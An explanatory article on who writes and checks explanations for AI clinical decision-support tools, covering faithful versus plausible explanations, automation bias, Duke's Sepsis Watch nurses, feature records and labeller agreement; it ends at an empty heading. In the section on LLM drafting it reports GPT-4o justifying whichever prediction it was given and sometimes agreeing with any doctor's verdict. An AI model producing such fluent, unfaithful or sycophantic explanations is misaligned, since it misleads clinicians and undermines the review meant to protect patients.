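# Specialist-in-the-loop design for AI clinical decision support: who writes the explanation and how human oversight is kept meaningful

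## What a decision-support model produces and who handles it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice for a decision about one patient's care. It might warn that two drugs interact or estimate a patient's chance of dying in intensive care. The earliest systems, from the late 1950s, applied hand-written rules. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual modern form, in which a machine-learning model processes the electronic health record and a screen shows clinicians the patient's data, alerts and recommendations, sometimes with an explanation.

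The model produces only a number or a label, which someone or something has to turn into words a clinician can act on. Specialist-in-the-loop design gives clinicians or other experts in the field defined tasks in that work, such as recording what the model's inputs mean, writing the text, or checking it against the model. The aim is to keep human oversight meaningful, which means that the person reviewing the advice has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and does change it when the advice is wrong.

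### One prediction, from the record to the decision

Take an invented model that estimates a surgical patient's risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within 72 hours of surgery. For one invented patient the estimate is 30%, against an average of 10%. Four inputs, or features, lie behind the difference:

- a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood
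- treatment with vancomycin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys
- the number of blood tests that staff ordered overnight
- the patient's age

The blood-test count differs from the other factors because blood tests don't cause kidney failure. But staff order more tests for patients they are worried about, so high counts tend to accompany poor outcomes in past records, and a model trained on those records can use the association.

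The model outputs the probability that a patient will develop the injury. If it is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% probability will develop the injury, so a single patient who stays well doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

An alert goes off when the predicted probability reaches a set threshold. Suppose the invented hospital sets its threshold at 20%. The patient at 30% triggers an alert, but a patient at 18%, with nearly twice the average risk, does not. A lower threshold would catch more injuries but cause more false alarms. Choosing a threshold requires weighing missed injuries against unnecessary alerts, however accurate the model is.

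The next output is attribution, a number for each feature that shows how far it moved this patient's estimate up or down. The most common method, SHAP, takes the difference between the patient's estimate and the average estimate and divides it among the features. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) found SHAP dominant in their field and describe a weakness that matters for kidney predictions. Creatinine and eGFR (an estimate of kidney filtration) carry much the same information, and SHAP can split the credit arbitrarily between features that overlap in this way. A more basic limit is that an attribution describes the model, not the patient's body. A large positive number for vancomycin means that the drug raised the estimate, but stopping the drug wouldn't necessarily lower the patient's risk.

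The explanation text presents the output and its reasons in sentences. A chart of SHAP values may inform a researcher, as Wang and colleagues point out, but a short summary in plain language suits an anaesthetist who is busy anaesthetising a patient. Real tools already work much like the invented one. Gambetti and colleagues describe MyRiskSurgery, which estimates the risk of complications after an operation, including acute kidney injury, and displays the three features that contributed most. With that layout, the invented tool would show only three of its four features.

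Finally, the clinician looking after the patient decides what to do, which might be to repeat the creatinine test, change the antibiotic, or do nothing.

### The people, and a phrase without a settled meaning

The developer builds the model and chooses its training data and attribution method. The specialist, a clinician or other expert in the field the model covers (here perhaps a kidney physician), helps build the model or checks its outputs and text. The treating clinician reads the explanation text and decides about the patient. The hospital deploys the tool, sets the threshold, and controls how much time anyone has for review. One person can hold two of these roles, and often does in small projects.

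*Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, a 2025 review of models for cervical cancer, found no explicit reference to medical specialists in 40.52% of the studies it covered, though some of those research teams may have consulted specialists without reporting it. In the other studies, specialists recruited and followed patients, assigned labels such as cancer stage, or compared the model's predictions with their own.

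"Specialist-in-the-loop" has no settled definition, and the better-known "human in the loop" has several. In *Modest doubt*, a study of maritime heritage records, the human is a domain expert who labels the data and then corrects the model's predictions. Medical writers more often mean the person at the point of use. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that law professor W. Nicholson Price II uses the phrase for individual clinicians reviewing each AI recommendation, and that he thinks current oversight relies on them too heavily. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (November 2026) uses it for any health-system employee who reviews an output and decides whether and how to use it, and reserves "human on the loop" for tools whose actions staff review afterwards. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*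 (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) lists verification, augmentation, active learning and "human-in-command" among the models in use, and notes the lack of standard frameworks for implementing them.

These differences affect which errors each person "in the loop" can catch. A kidney physician who wrote down in March what the blood-test count means has never seen the patient who triggers an alert in November. The junior surgeon who gets that alert has the patient in front of them, but probably doesn't know that the model uses a blood-test count. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, makes a related distinction between AI that informs a person's judgement and AI drafts that a person must correct and sign off. The junior surgeon does the first kind of work, and a specialist who approves explanation text before it goes live does the second.

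### Text that sounds right and text that is right

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) sets out two standards for an explanation. A plausible explanation is convincing and fits human reasoning. A faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

Suppose the invented patient's alert said, "Risk is raised because low blood pressure during the operation reduced blood flow to the kidneys." This would be a false account of what drove the output, because the invented model has no blood-pressure input. Most surgeons would still accept it because it is plausible. Wang and colleagues note that sustained low pressure under anaesthesia is associated with kidney injury, and this patient may have had low pressure during the operation.

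A faithful sentence can seem less plausible to readers. "Risk is raised partly because staff ordered many blood tests overnight" is true of the model but looks like a mistake. Asking clinicians whether an explanation seems sensible therefore tests its plausibility and not its faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a doctor may spot flawed medical reasoning that a layperson finds convincing, but that expertise doesn't help with the blood-pressure sentence, which contains no medical error. Wang and colleagues warn that a heatmap over a medical image can also highlight anatomically sensible regions while representing the model's computation imperfectly.

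### A language model as writer or as adviser

A large language model (LLM), a model that generates text, can enter this process in two ways that people often confuse.

An LLM used as a writer puts the output of a separate predictive model into words. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a conventional model to predict deaths in intensive care and had an LLM explain individual predictions. They describe a prompt that contained the patient's data and the predicted probability but not the feature attributions, so the LLM's stated reasons were guesses. In the 14 cases where they could compare the text with the predictive model's top three SHAP features, the explanations scored a fairly respectable 0.67 out of 1 for plausibility on an automated measure. Their overlap with the top features averaged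 only 0.17 out of 1, and half of the cases had no overlap.

Zhu and colleagues then split the job into four steps, one of them devoted to clinical guidelines. The score for grounding in guidelines rose from 0.14 to 0.76, while the overlap with the model's features fell to 0.08. With only 14 cases and one very small LLM, these results are weak evidence of how a current system would perform, but they do show that grounding in guidelines can improve while overlap with the model's features declines. *NEURON* (2026) more directly builds the LLM's narrative from the SHAP attributions. Herrewijnen and colleagues caution that even when the attributions are faithful, an LLM may over-interpret them, leave some out, or invent causal claims.

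An LLM used as an adviser both makes the recommendation and explains it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested workflows in which clinicians and an LLM collaborate on a diagnosis. In this role there is no separate predictive model, so there is no list of attributions to check the explanation against. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such self-explanations are faithful, because an LLM generates the explanation by the same process as the answer and has no access to a record of how it produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

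Self-explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which some models predict how another model will behave, with and without that model's explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. For the best performers, they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, which is a real gain but left most of them uncorrected.

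*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale that helps to distinguish the two arrangements. It places transforming and aggregating information one level below decision support, where the LLM gives recommendations and personalised advice, and each level calls for different evidence. An LLM can move from the lower level to the higher one within a single sentence. If it puts the hypothetical kidney prediction into words and adds "consider stopping vancomycin", it has given advice that the predictive model never produced and that the model's testing did not cover.

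### Relying on advice too much or too little

Automation bias, a concept from aviation, is the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, separates two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following the aid without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Skitka had students run simulated flight tasks, some with a monitoring aid, and told those with the aid that it could fail but the gauges never did. Students with the aid did better overall, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18.

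Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, applied the distinction to medicine using a simulated prescribing system. The system gave no alert for a dangerous prescription and a false alert for a safe one. A medical student who prescribed the dangerous drug made an omission error, and one who withheld the safe drug because of the alert made a commission error. Carelessness does not fully explain such errors. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

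The invented kidney model could lead to both errors. In an omission error, the patient at 18% sets off no alert, so the treating clinician assumes all is well and doesn't look at the creatinine trend. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical decision support, treats reassurance from a low score or the absence of an alert as a separate mechanism. For a commission error, suppose a new ward routine doubles everyone's overnight blood tests. The estimates rise for no medical reason, and a clinician responds by stopping vancomycin in a patient who needs it for an infection.

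Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means rejecting correct advice. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a likely case from Copenhagen, where a model listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The model detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone. The alerts came without reasons, which may be why the dispatchers disregarded them. The number of false alarms is another possible cause, and Hildt notes that no study has investigated why it happened.

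Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, conclude that both over-reliance and under-reliance have been documented in medicine, and that under-reliance is more common in some settings. Novices tend to over-rely because they are worse at detecting errors, while experts may under-rely. The measurement of reliance is less settled than its definitions suggest. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that the concepts were still fragmented and that 20 of the experiments had recruited novices. Reliance is also harder to judge when a model gives a probability. Clinicians can often establish afterwards whether overriding a label or a recommended drug was right. But when the predicted risk is 30%, seven in ten patients will stay well even if the estimate is perfect, so one good outcome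 after an override doesn't show that the override was right.

### When the check depends on the text

The usual safeguard against these problems is review by the treating clinician. BMJ (2026) traces the idea of a "clinician in the loop" to engineering, and objects that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention must also oversee black-box algorithms. Under this pressure, they often read only the system's explanation text. They have to look elsewhere for the attributions, training data and list of inputs, and may not have access to them at all.

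An error in the text can then defeat the review meant to catch errors. A conscientious clinician who checks the false sentence about low blood pressure against the anaesthetic record finds a dip in pressure, which is common, and becomes more confident in the estimate, even though the model never used that reason. The sentence also left out the blood-test count, the one feature that a clinician who knew about the new ward routine could have dismissed immediately. Fluent wording may make matters worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that confident machine-written language deepens automation bias, though it found no study that had tested this directly.

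Clinicians can examine the patient, read the chart and ask a colleague, and what they find will often conflict with an estimate that is wildly wrong. But they cannot learn from these sources why the model arrived at 30%. They depend on the text for that, so somebody has to check the text against the model before it reaches them.

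## Deciding who writes the explanation and who checks it

Somebody has to write the sentence that tells a surgeon about a 30% risk of kidney injury, and somebody has to check it. A hospital can divide the two jobs in five ways:

1. A specialist writes each text by hand.
2. Specialists write fixed templates, and software fills in each patient's details.
3. An LLM drafts each text and a specialist signs it.
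4. An LLM drafts each text and only the treating clinician reviews it.
5. An LLM writes each text and nobody reviews it before use.

| Option | What the writer has to go on | Typical error | Cost | Who answers for the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist writes | Medical knowledge and the chart, but often little about the model | A sound medical reason that the model never used | Several specialist minutes per text | The specialist |
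| Templates | Knowledge of the features, but not of the patient | One bad sentence, repeated for every patient it fits | Hours or weeks at the start, then upkeep | The specialists who approved the templates |
| LLM drafts, specialist signs | Whatever the prompt contains | An invented reason that the signer lets through | A few specialist minutes per text | The specialist who signed |
| LLM drafts, treating clinician reviews | Whatever the prompt contains | An invented reason that happens to fit the patient | The treating clinician's time | Unclear, but probably the treating clinician |
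| LLM writes, no review | Whatever the prompt contains | Any invented reason, found late or never | Almost nothing per text | The hospital or the developer |

The last column shows who would have to defend the sentence to a colleague, though a court might hold someone else liable.

### Doctors who write for other doctors

Hospitals already pay for work similar to writing each explanation by hand. When a physician orders a chest X-ray, a radiologist writes a report on what the image shows and what it probably means. Pathologists do the same for tissue samples. Both specialists explain results that the doctor can't easily read unaided.

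For *CheXplain* (2020), a project on explaining AI readings of chest X-rays, computer scientists surveyed 38 radiologists and 39 referring physicians, the doctors who send patients for imaging. They asked both groups matching questions about how radiologists explain their findings, then asked the referring physicians what they would want from an imagined "AI radiologist". From the survey and the design sessions that followed, they concluded that the two groups need different things. Radiologists tend to want explanation, an account of how the image led to the result. Referring physicians care more about justification, evidence from outside the image that the result is right, such as the patient's previous X-ray or the prevalence of the disease.

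In the invented kidney example, the specialist who checks the text needs the attributions. The surgeon may care more about last week's creatinine, or about how often the model is right for similar patients. It's hard to serve both readers in two sentences, so whoever writes the text has to know which reader it is for.

A justification can also mislead when everything in it is true. Six medical professionals tried the *CheXplain* prototype, which displayed a patient's earlier X-rays for comparison, and two of them thought the AI had analysed those images too, when it had used only the current one. A writer who adds last week's creatinine to the kidney alert should therefore make clear whether the model used it. The evidence here is thin, because it comes from small samples and a survey about an AI that few of the respondents could have used, but it is easy to imagine the same confusion on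 a ward.

The comparison with radiology is limited because a radiologist can reach a conclusion directly from the image, while a kidney physician who writes up the 30% estimate has only a number and some attributions, and can't redo the model's calculation by eye. The physician can read the chart and form their own view of the patient, but that second opinion doesn't explain the model's estimate.

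Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) take a different lesson from the laboratory in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. Doctors act on blood results without knowing exactly how the tests work, because regulation ensures that they are reliable. On this view, the output of a well-validated model might not need an explanation at all. Sendak and colleagues had tried this at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina.

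### The nurses of Sepsis Watch

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can destroy organs within hours. In November 2018, Duke's emergency department began using Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model that recalculated each adult patient's risk every hour. The team chose not to explain the scores. Experts disagree about how to define sepsis, and the recommended treatment is much the same whatever the cause, so clinical leaders were willing to trade interpretability for better predictions. The team gave staff a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, modelled on a drug label, which warned that high scores come without a rationale.

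The Sepsis Watch team put a nurse between the model and the physician because an earlier alert system had gone badly. Elish (2018) reports in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* that nurses dismissed 63.4% of that system's alerts. Sendak and colleagues report that 86% of its notifications were cancelled and that a pop-up fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients.

The nurse came from the hospital's rapid response team and carried a tablet with an app that showed patients who already met the criteria for sepsis on black cards and patients with a risk score above 60% on red ones. The nurse phoned the emergency physician about every black or red card. If the physician agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracked the treatment steps until staff had finished them. The nurse had no authority to diagnose or treat sepsis independently. The emergency physicians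 didn't see the app, so the phone call took the place of a written explanation.

These calls were awkward to make. At the red-card threshold, the model's positive predictive value was 20%, so about four in five warnings were false alarms. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, nurse Dina Sarro recalls doctors asking why the AI had picked out a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she says.

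The nurses found a way round this that the designers hadn't planned. Before phoning, they read through the patient's chart so that they could present the whole clinical picture and answer questions. Sendak and colleagues found that the nurses became expert at assessing patients, a task nurses traditionally do in person, from a distance. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this kind of work "repair". The nurses had to manage the professional hierarchy between themselves and the doctors, and think carefully about how to deliver a risk score. Elish and Watkins argue that institutions tend to overlook and undervalue such work.

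In *CheXplain*'s terms, the nurses supplied justification. A nurse could tell the physician that the patient had a fever and a rising lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply), but not how much each had contributed to the score. This matters because the model's inputs included things clinicians do when they already suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics and measuring lactate, as Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues explain in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. A physician's own suspicion could therefore raise the score, and the physician could then mistake the nurse's call for independent confirmation. Neither account of the programme reports that this happened, but a nurse reading the chart would have struggled to spot it. The overnight blood-test count in the invented kidney model creates the same problem.

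The benefit to patients is less clear than the benefit to the workflow. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built the tool, reports that compliance with the three-hour sepsis treatment bundle, a set of steps that US hospitals must report on, has doubled since launch. That figure must use a different measure from the team's earlier paper, in which 51% of emergency patients with sepsis had already received three main bundle items on time before launch, because doubling 51% would exceed 100%. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the nurses' calls from that of the training, the weekly reports and everything else that changed. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* cites a systematic review that found no evidence linking compliance with lower mortality. The Duke accounts are much better evidence that a skilled intermediary can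 get doctors to engage with an unexplained score than that patients benefit.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) describes a programme that used nurses as Duke did. Nurses working remotely reviewed the records of patients flagged by a model, then passed their findings to rapid response teams. Elsewhere, alerts go straight to bedside staff. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a Nevada emergency department where a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman who had just arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. In response, the charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to take her to a room immediately.

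### When an LLM does the drafting

An LLM can produce an explanation far more cheaply than a nurse working by phone. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on LLMs that support human decisions and identified 17 roles for the LLM, including second opinion, judge of other outputs, and source of counterarguments. Ten of the papers used an LLM to explain another model's prediction, as the kidney tool might, and 19 had an LLM explain its own. Many of the papers neither tested nor discussed whether the explanations were faithful.

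Chappidi and colleagues also ran a test whose results should worry anyone who plans to sign LLM drafts. They gave GPT-4o, now an old model, 100 radiology reports from patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. In one condition, the prompt included another AI model's supposed prediction, positive or negative, and asked for an explanation of it. For one report, GPT-4o's explanation of a positive prediction was that a small defect in an artery indicated an embolism. When the prediction was negative, its explanation was that the same defect might not meet the threshold for a definite diagnosis.

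Both sentences are acceptable radiology, so a specialist who saw only one of them would probably sign it, but would learn nothing from it about whether the prediction was right. In some cases the LLM's text pointed to a likely error instead of supporting the prediction, but the specialist can't count on that.

An LLM used as the checker can also be swayed by the opinion it is checking. In another condition, the prompt gave a doctor's verdict and asked for a second opinion. For six of the 100 reports, GPT-4o agreed with the doctor whichever verdict the prompt contained. Six in 100 is a small share, and newer models may well do better, but the result suggests keeping the first opinion out of the prompt when the aim is an independent check.

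Specialist review can also gradually decline during a project. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The study covered only one team, working outside medicine, but people who have tried to get busy experts to label data will recognize the pattern.

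The developers originally wanted recordings of real consultations, but these would have raised privacy problems, so they paid 18 teaching experts to type replies to a simulated lecturer. This produced just over 130 conversations, too few for training, so the developers used them to generate 1,000 synthetic ones, which they had no time to evaluate directly. They then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers against agreed criteria and give a written reason for each rating, but this proved too tedious. The developers rated the answers themselves instead, reasoning that after several workshops they had a fair idea of what the experts would say. They also used an LLM judge, but its scores shifted when they changed the prompt.

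The team regarded expert review as the ideal, but developers and an LLM ended up doing most of the review. Nobody seems to have acted carelessly, because the project was short of time and each step saved some.

One expert could manage only two or three simulated conversations at a sitting, about 15 to 20 minutes' work, before the task became repetitive. The same expert was uneasy about giving professional "tips and tricks" to a system that might take over part of the job. Another kept losing track of whether the group was judging the chatbot or the criteria for the LLM judge. Szymanski and colleagues recommend teaching experts how the system will use their input, telling them plainly where their knowledge will end up, and scheduling regular times for them to review the work. A hospital that recruits kidney physicians to sign texts would need to do the same and pay them for their time.

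### Ten hours a day

Suppose the hypothetical kidney tool produces 200 outputs a day, and a specialist spends three minutes on each explanation, enough to read it, compare it with the attributions and glance at the chart. The reviews would take ten hours a day, or 70 hours over a seven-day week, which is nearly enough work to occupy two physicians full-time.

For comparison, Sendak and colleagues estimate that the whole Sepsis Watch project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting trainees. Signing every kidney text would take that many hours in a little over two years. The three minutes per text is a guess. At one minute, the daily total falls to three hours and 20 minutes, though that is probably too little time to check a text against a model. If the specialist writes each text from scratch and takes ten minutes, the daily total rises to more than 33 hours.

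**Signing every text** means that someone with medical training reads each patient's explanation and might notice that the tool has produced a kidney-injury warning for someone already on dialysis. Besides taking the ten hours, this delays the explanations. If outputs arrive evenly around the clock and the specialist signs them in one daily session, the average text waits 12 hours. The kidney model predicts injury within 72 hours, so on average a sixth of that period has passed before the surgeon can read the explanation. The specialist's attention may also lapse. The teaching expert tired after 20 minutes of work that was more interesting than reading a 150th kidney summary, and a signature is worth little if the specialist has stopped looking for errors.

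**Signing only high-stakes texts** takes far less time than signing all of them. Duke's emergency department had about 200 visits a day, with about 14 patients meeting the sepsis criteria and about seven more at high risk. At three minutes each, 21 texts would take just over an hour, which a hospital could plausibly add to someone's day.

The difficulty is deciding which texts are high-stakes. If the hospital uses the model's threshold, the specialist never sees the texts for patients whose risk the model has wrongly placed below it. In the invented example, the patient at 18% falls just below the 20% threshold, so a falsely reassuring text would go out unread. Checking a random sample of 20 low-risk texts a day would take another hour and would catch some recurring faults but miss most individual ones. It would also make sense to send the specialist any text in which an odd feature, such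 as the blood-test count, contributed most.

**Approving templates once** takes even less time. The invented model has four features, each of which can raise or lower the estimate, so the specialists need to agree on eight sentences for the features, plus one for patients above the threshold and one for those below. If they spend half an hour on each of these ten sentences, they finish in five hours, half the time needed for a single day's signing.

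With templates, software assembles the sentences, so no specialist reads each finished explanation, and two sentences that are each correct may be confusing together. If the tool shows three of four features, there are only 32 combinations, and a specialist could read them all in an afternoon, but with 100 features there are about 1.3 million. Template errors also repeat. For example, the approved sentence "Frequent blood tests suggest that staff are concerned about this patient" would become false for the entire ward when a new testing routine began, and the tool would keep showing it until someone noticed. One correction would then fix it for everybody, whereas the next writer learns from an error in a hand-written text only if someone passes it on.

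### Whether the specialist should be the author

The best argument for having specialists write the explanations is that they know how other doctors will misread a sentence. "Vancomycin raised this estimate" is a correct statement about the invented model, but a tired surgeon may take it as advice to stop the drug, and a kidney physician would anticipate that. A specialist can also withhold an explanation when the output is absurd, and can answer questions by phone afterwards. The referring physicians in the *CheXplain* survey described calling a radiologist or colleague as an effective way to get information, even though the wait ran from 15 minutes to a day and only 56% were satisfied with that.

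Involving a specialist also adds cost and delay, and it creates two problems that more staff wouldn't solve. The first is that the specialist hasn't seen the patient and may not know what the surgeon knows, such as that the creatinine sample came from the wrong arm or that the patient stopped vancomycin yesterday.

The other, which seems to me the more serious, is that the specialist may not know how the model works.

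A kidney physician with only the 30% estimate and the chart will look for a medical reason and may well write, in good faith, the false sentence about low blood pressure. Zhu and colleagues' LLM failed in the same way when its prompt left out the attributions. A specialist's signature would make the mistake more convincing. Giving the specialist the attributions and the list of inputs removes much of the problem, but the confusion in the teaching workshops suggests that a short briefing won't be enough.

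Specialists' time is therefore probably best spent writing templates and reviewing a chosen share of the finished texts, with someone near the patient, like Duke's nurses, available to discuss the result. Having specialists write or sign every text is hard to justify at 200 a day, though it could suit a tool that produces five a day. For the invented kidney model, an LLM would probably add little to ten well-written sentences. The choice is harder for a model with 100 features, because templates may read like a list and an LLM could produce something a surgeon would finish reading. A hospital that uses an LLM has to put the attributions in the prompt and also give them to the signer to check the draft against.

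## Having specialists annotate features and labels

A kidney physician can't write a sensible template for a feature without knowing what it measures, and a column name in a database rarely makes that clear. The model also needs labels, which are verdicts on whether each past patient developed the injury, and it will learn any mistakes they contain. Specialists can help with both in six steps:

1. The developer lists every feature and how the software calculates it.
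2. Specialists fill in a record for each feature, giving its name, unit, plausible range, expected direction and permitted wording, and whether it reflects the patient's body or the staff's behaviour.
3. At least two specialists label the outcome in the same past cases, without seeing each other's answers.
4. The developer measures how much they disagree.
5. The specialists settle the disagreements, or state which ones they couldn't settle.
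6. Someone writes down who made each decision, when, and why.

### What the fields are for

The plausible range helps catch numbers that aren't measurements. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) worked with the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 91% of whom had a recorded heart rate of zero. A zero meant that nobody had measured the rate or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, which covers almost every healthy adult. A specialist who had written "30 to 220 beats per minute" in a feature record would have quickly exposed the zeros.

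The expected direction is whether a higher value should raise or lower the estimate. In *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025) have an LLM suggest the factors behind a decision, then work with experts to phrase each factor so that improving it never makes the outcome worse. They limit the method to decisions where this assumption is plausible. It wouldn't suit heart rate, because very slow and very fast rates are both dangerous, so the record also needs an option for "risky at either extreme".

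The last field, body or behaviour, affects the wording most. A useful starting point is *An Annotated Corpus of Textual Explanations for Clinical Decision Support* (Roller, Burchardt and colleagues, 2022), a collection of physician-written explanations. Eight physicians estimated the risk of rejection, graft loss and infection in kidney-transplant patients and justified each estimate in a few sentences. Two physicians then annotated the resulting 720 notes, marking a factor as a "risk factor" if it helps to cause or prevent the outcome and as a "symptom" if it results from the outcome.

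In the invented kidney model, vancomycin is a risk factor and a rise in creatinine is a symptom. A surgeon might protect the kidneys by stopping the drug, but not by lowering the creatinine reading.

The overnight blood-test count fits neither category, because it records something the staff did. Roller and colleagues found a similar feature when they compared the physicians' notes with a machine-learning model for the same task. The physicians wrote most often about creatinine. The model also used creatinine, but its most important features for predicting rejection included the number of lab values in the past 60 days. They thought this was very different from any explanation a human would give, but suggested that it might reflect the treating physician's concern.

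Physicians wrote half of the notes after seeing the model's risk score and its most influential features, so not all of the notes show how physicians reason unaided.

### The record for overnight blood tests

Other hospital data support the idea that test counts reflect clinicians' worry. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients whom anaesthetists had graded as severely ill (class 4 on their standard scale) had 5.05 times as many days with lab results as healthy patients (class 1). Hospitals collect most routine samples in the early morning, so a test at an unusual hour often means that someone is worried. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, describes evidence that the time of day when staff order a test predicts death, in some cases better than the test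 result does.

A completed record for the invented feature might look like this:

| Field | Entry (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Name | Number of blood tests ordered overnight |
| Unit | Orders per patient between 20:00 and 06:00, with a panel of tests counting as one |
| Plausible range | 0 to 12. Zero means no orders, and a blank means missing data |
| Expected direction | More tests, higher estimate |
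| Body or behaviour | Staff behaviour, mainly a clinician's worry and partly ward routine |
| Permitted wording | "The estimate is higher partly because staff ordered [number] blood tests overnight." |
| Forbidden wording | Anything that calls the tests a cause of kidney injury or suggests ordering fewer |
| Review when | The ward changes its testing routine |
| Decided by | Two nephrologists (kidney physicians) and a ward nurse, 12 March |

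A sentence such as "Frequent blood tests increased this patient's risk of kidney injury" would be false, because the tests raised only the model's estimate of that risk. Cancelling tomorrow's tests would lower the estimate without helping the kidneys, and would leave them worse off if the tests would have revealed a problem.

The permitted sentence reports only the orders, not the worry that prompted them, so it would still be true if the testing routine changed. The nurse is included because nephrologists may not know what the night staff order by default.

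### The pneumonia model and asthma

Caruana and colleagues describe the best-known case of a model learning from staff behaviour, a large project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

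People without medical training could see that the rule was odd, but it took doctors to explain it. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team raised the rule at the next project meeting, and the doctors concluded that it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Using the pattern to send asthmatic patients home would have deprived them of the care that had lowered their death rate.

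The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The team rejected the neural networks because, although it could have fixed the asthma problem, it couldn't tell what else they had learned.

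Caruana and colleagues returned to the data two decades later with a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. The asthma pattern reappeared, along with two similar patterns the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower risk. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with no measurement of blood urea nitrogen (another kidney test), presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. A specialist can look at a curve in this kind of model and flatten or redraw it.

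Whether a curve needs redrawing depends on how the model will be used. Caruana (2022) says in a talk that the same pneumonia model suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients under usual care, and asthmatic patients who receive that care do survive more often. A feature record should therefore state what the tool is for.

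### Labelling the outcome

Some labels come straight from the data. Doctors usually define acute kidney injury by a rise in creatinine or a fall in urine output, and software can check both. Specialists have to judge cases where the earlier creatinine value is missing or the rise might have another explanation.

Suppose two nephrologists label 100 such cases from the invented hospital:

| | Nephrologist B: yes | Nephrologist B: no | Total |
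|---|---|---|---|
| **Nephrologist A: yes** | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| **Nephrologist A: no** | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 75 of the 100 cases, but two people who labelled at random would agree on some cases too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.75, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A says yes in 45% of cases and B in 40%, so by chance they would both say yes in 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 of cases and both say no in 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33. That makes $p_e$ 0.18 + 0.33 = 0.51, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49. The nephrologists achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

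Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, use a scale on which an agreement score of 0.49 is "weak", as is anything from 0.40 to 0.59. Yet they call 0.579 "moderate" on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two people. These labels are conventions, so it's better to report the number and the table behind it.

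When the outcome is rare, raw agreement alone can make the labelling look more reliable than it is. If the nephrologists labelled 100 ordinary surgical patients, they might both say yes in 6 cases, both say no in 85, and disagree on the other 9, with one saying yes in 5 of them and the other in 4. They would agree on 91% of cases, but kappa would be only 0.52.

### What averaging would hide

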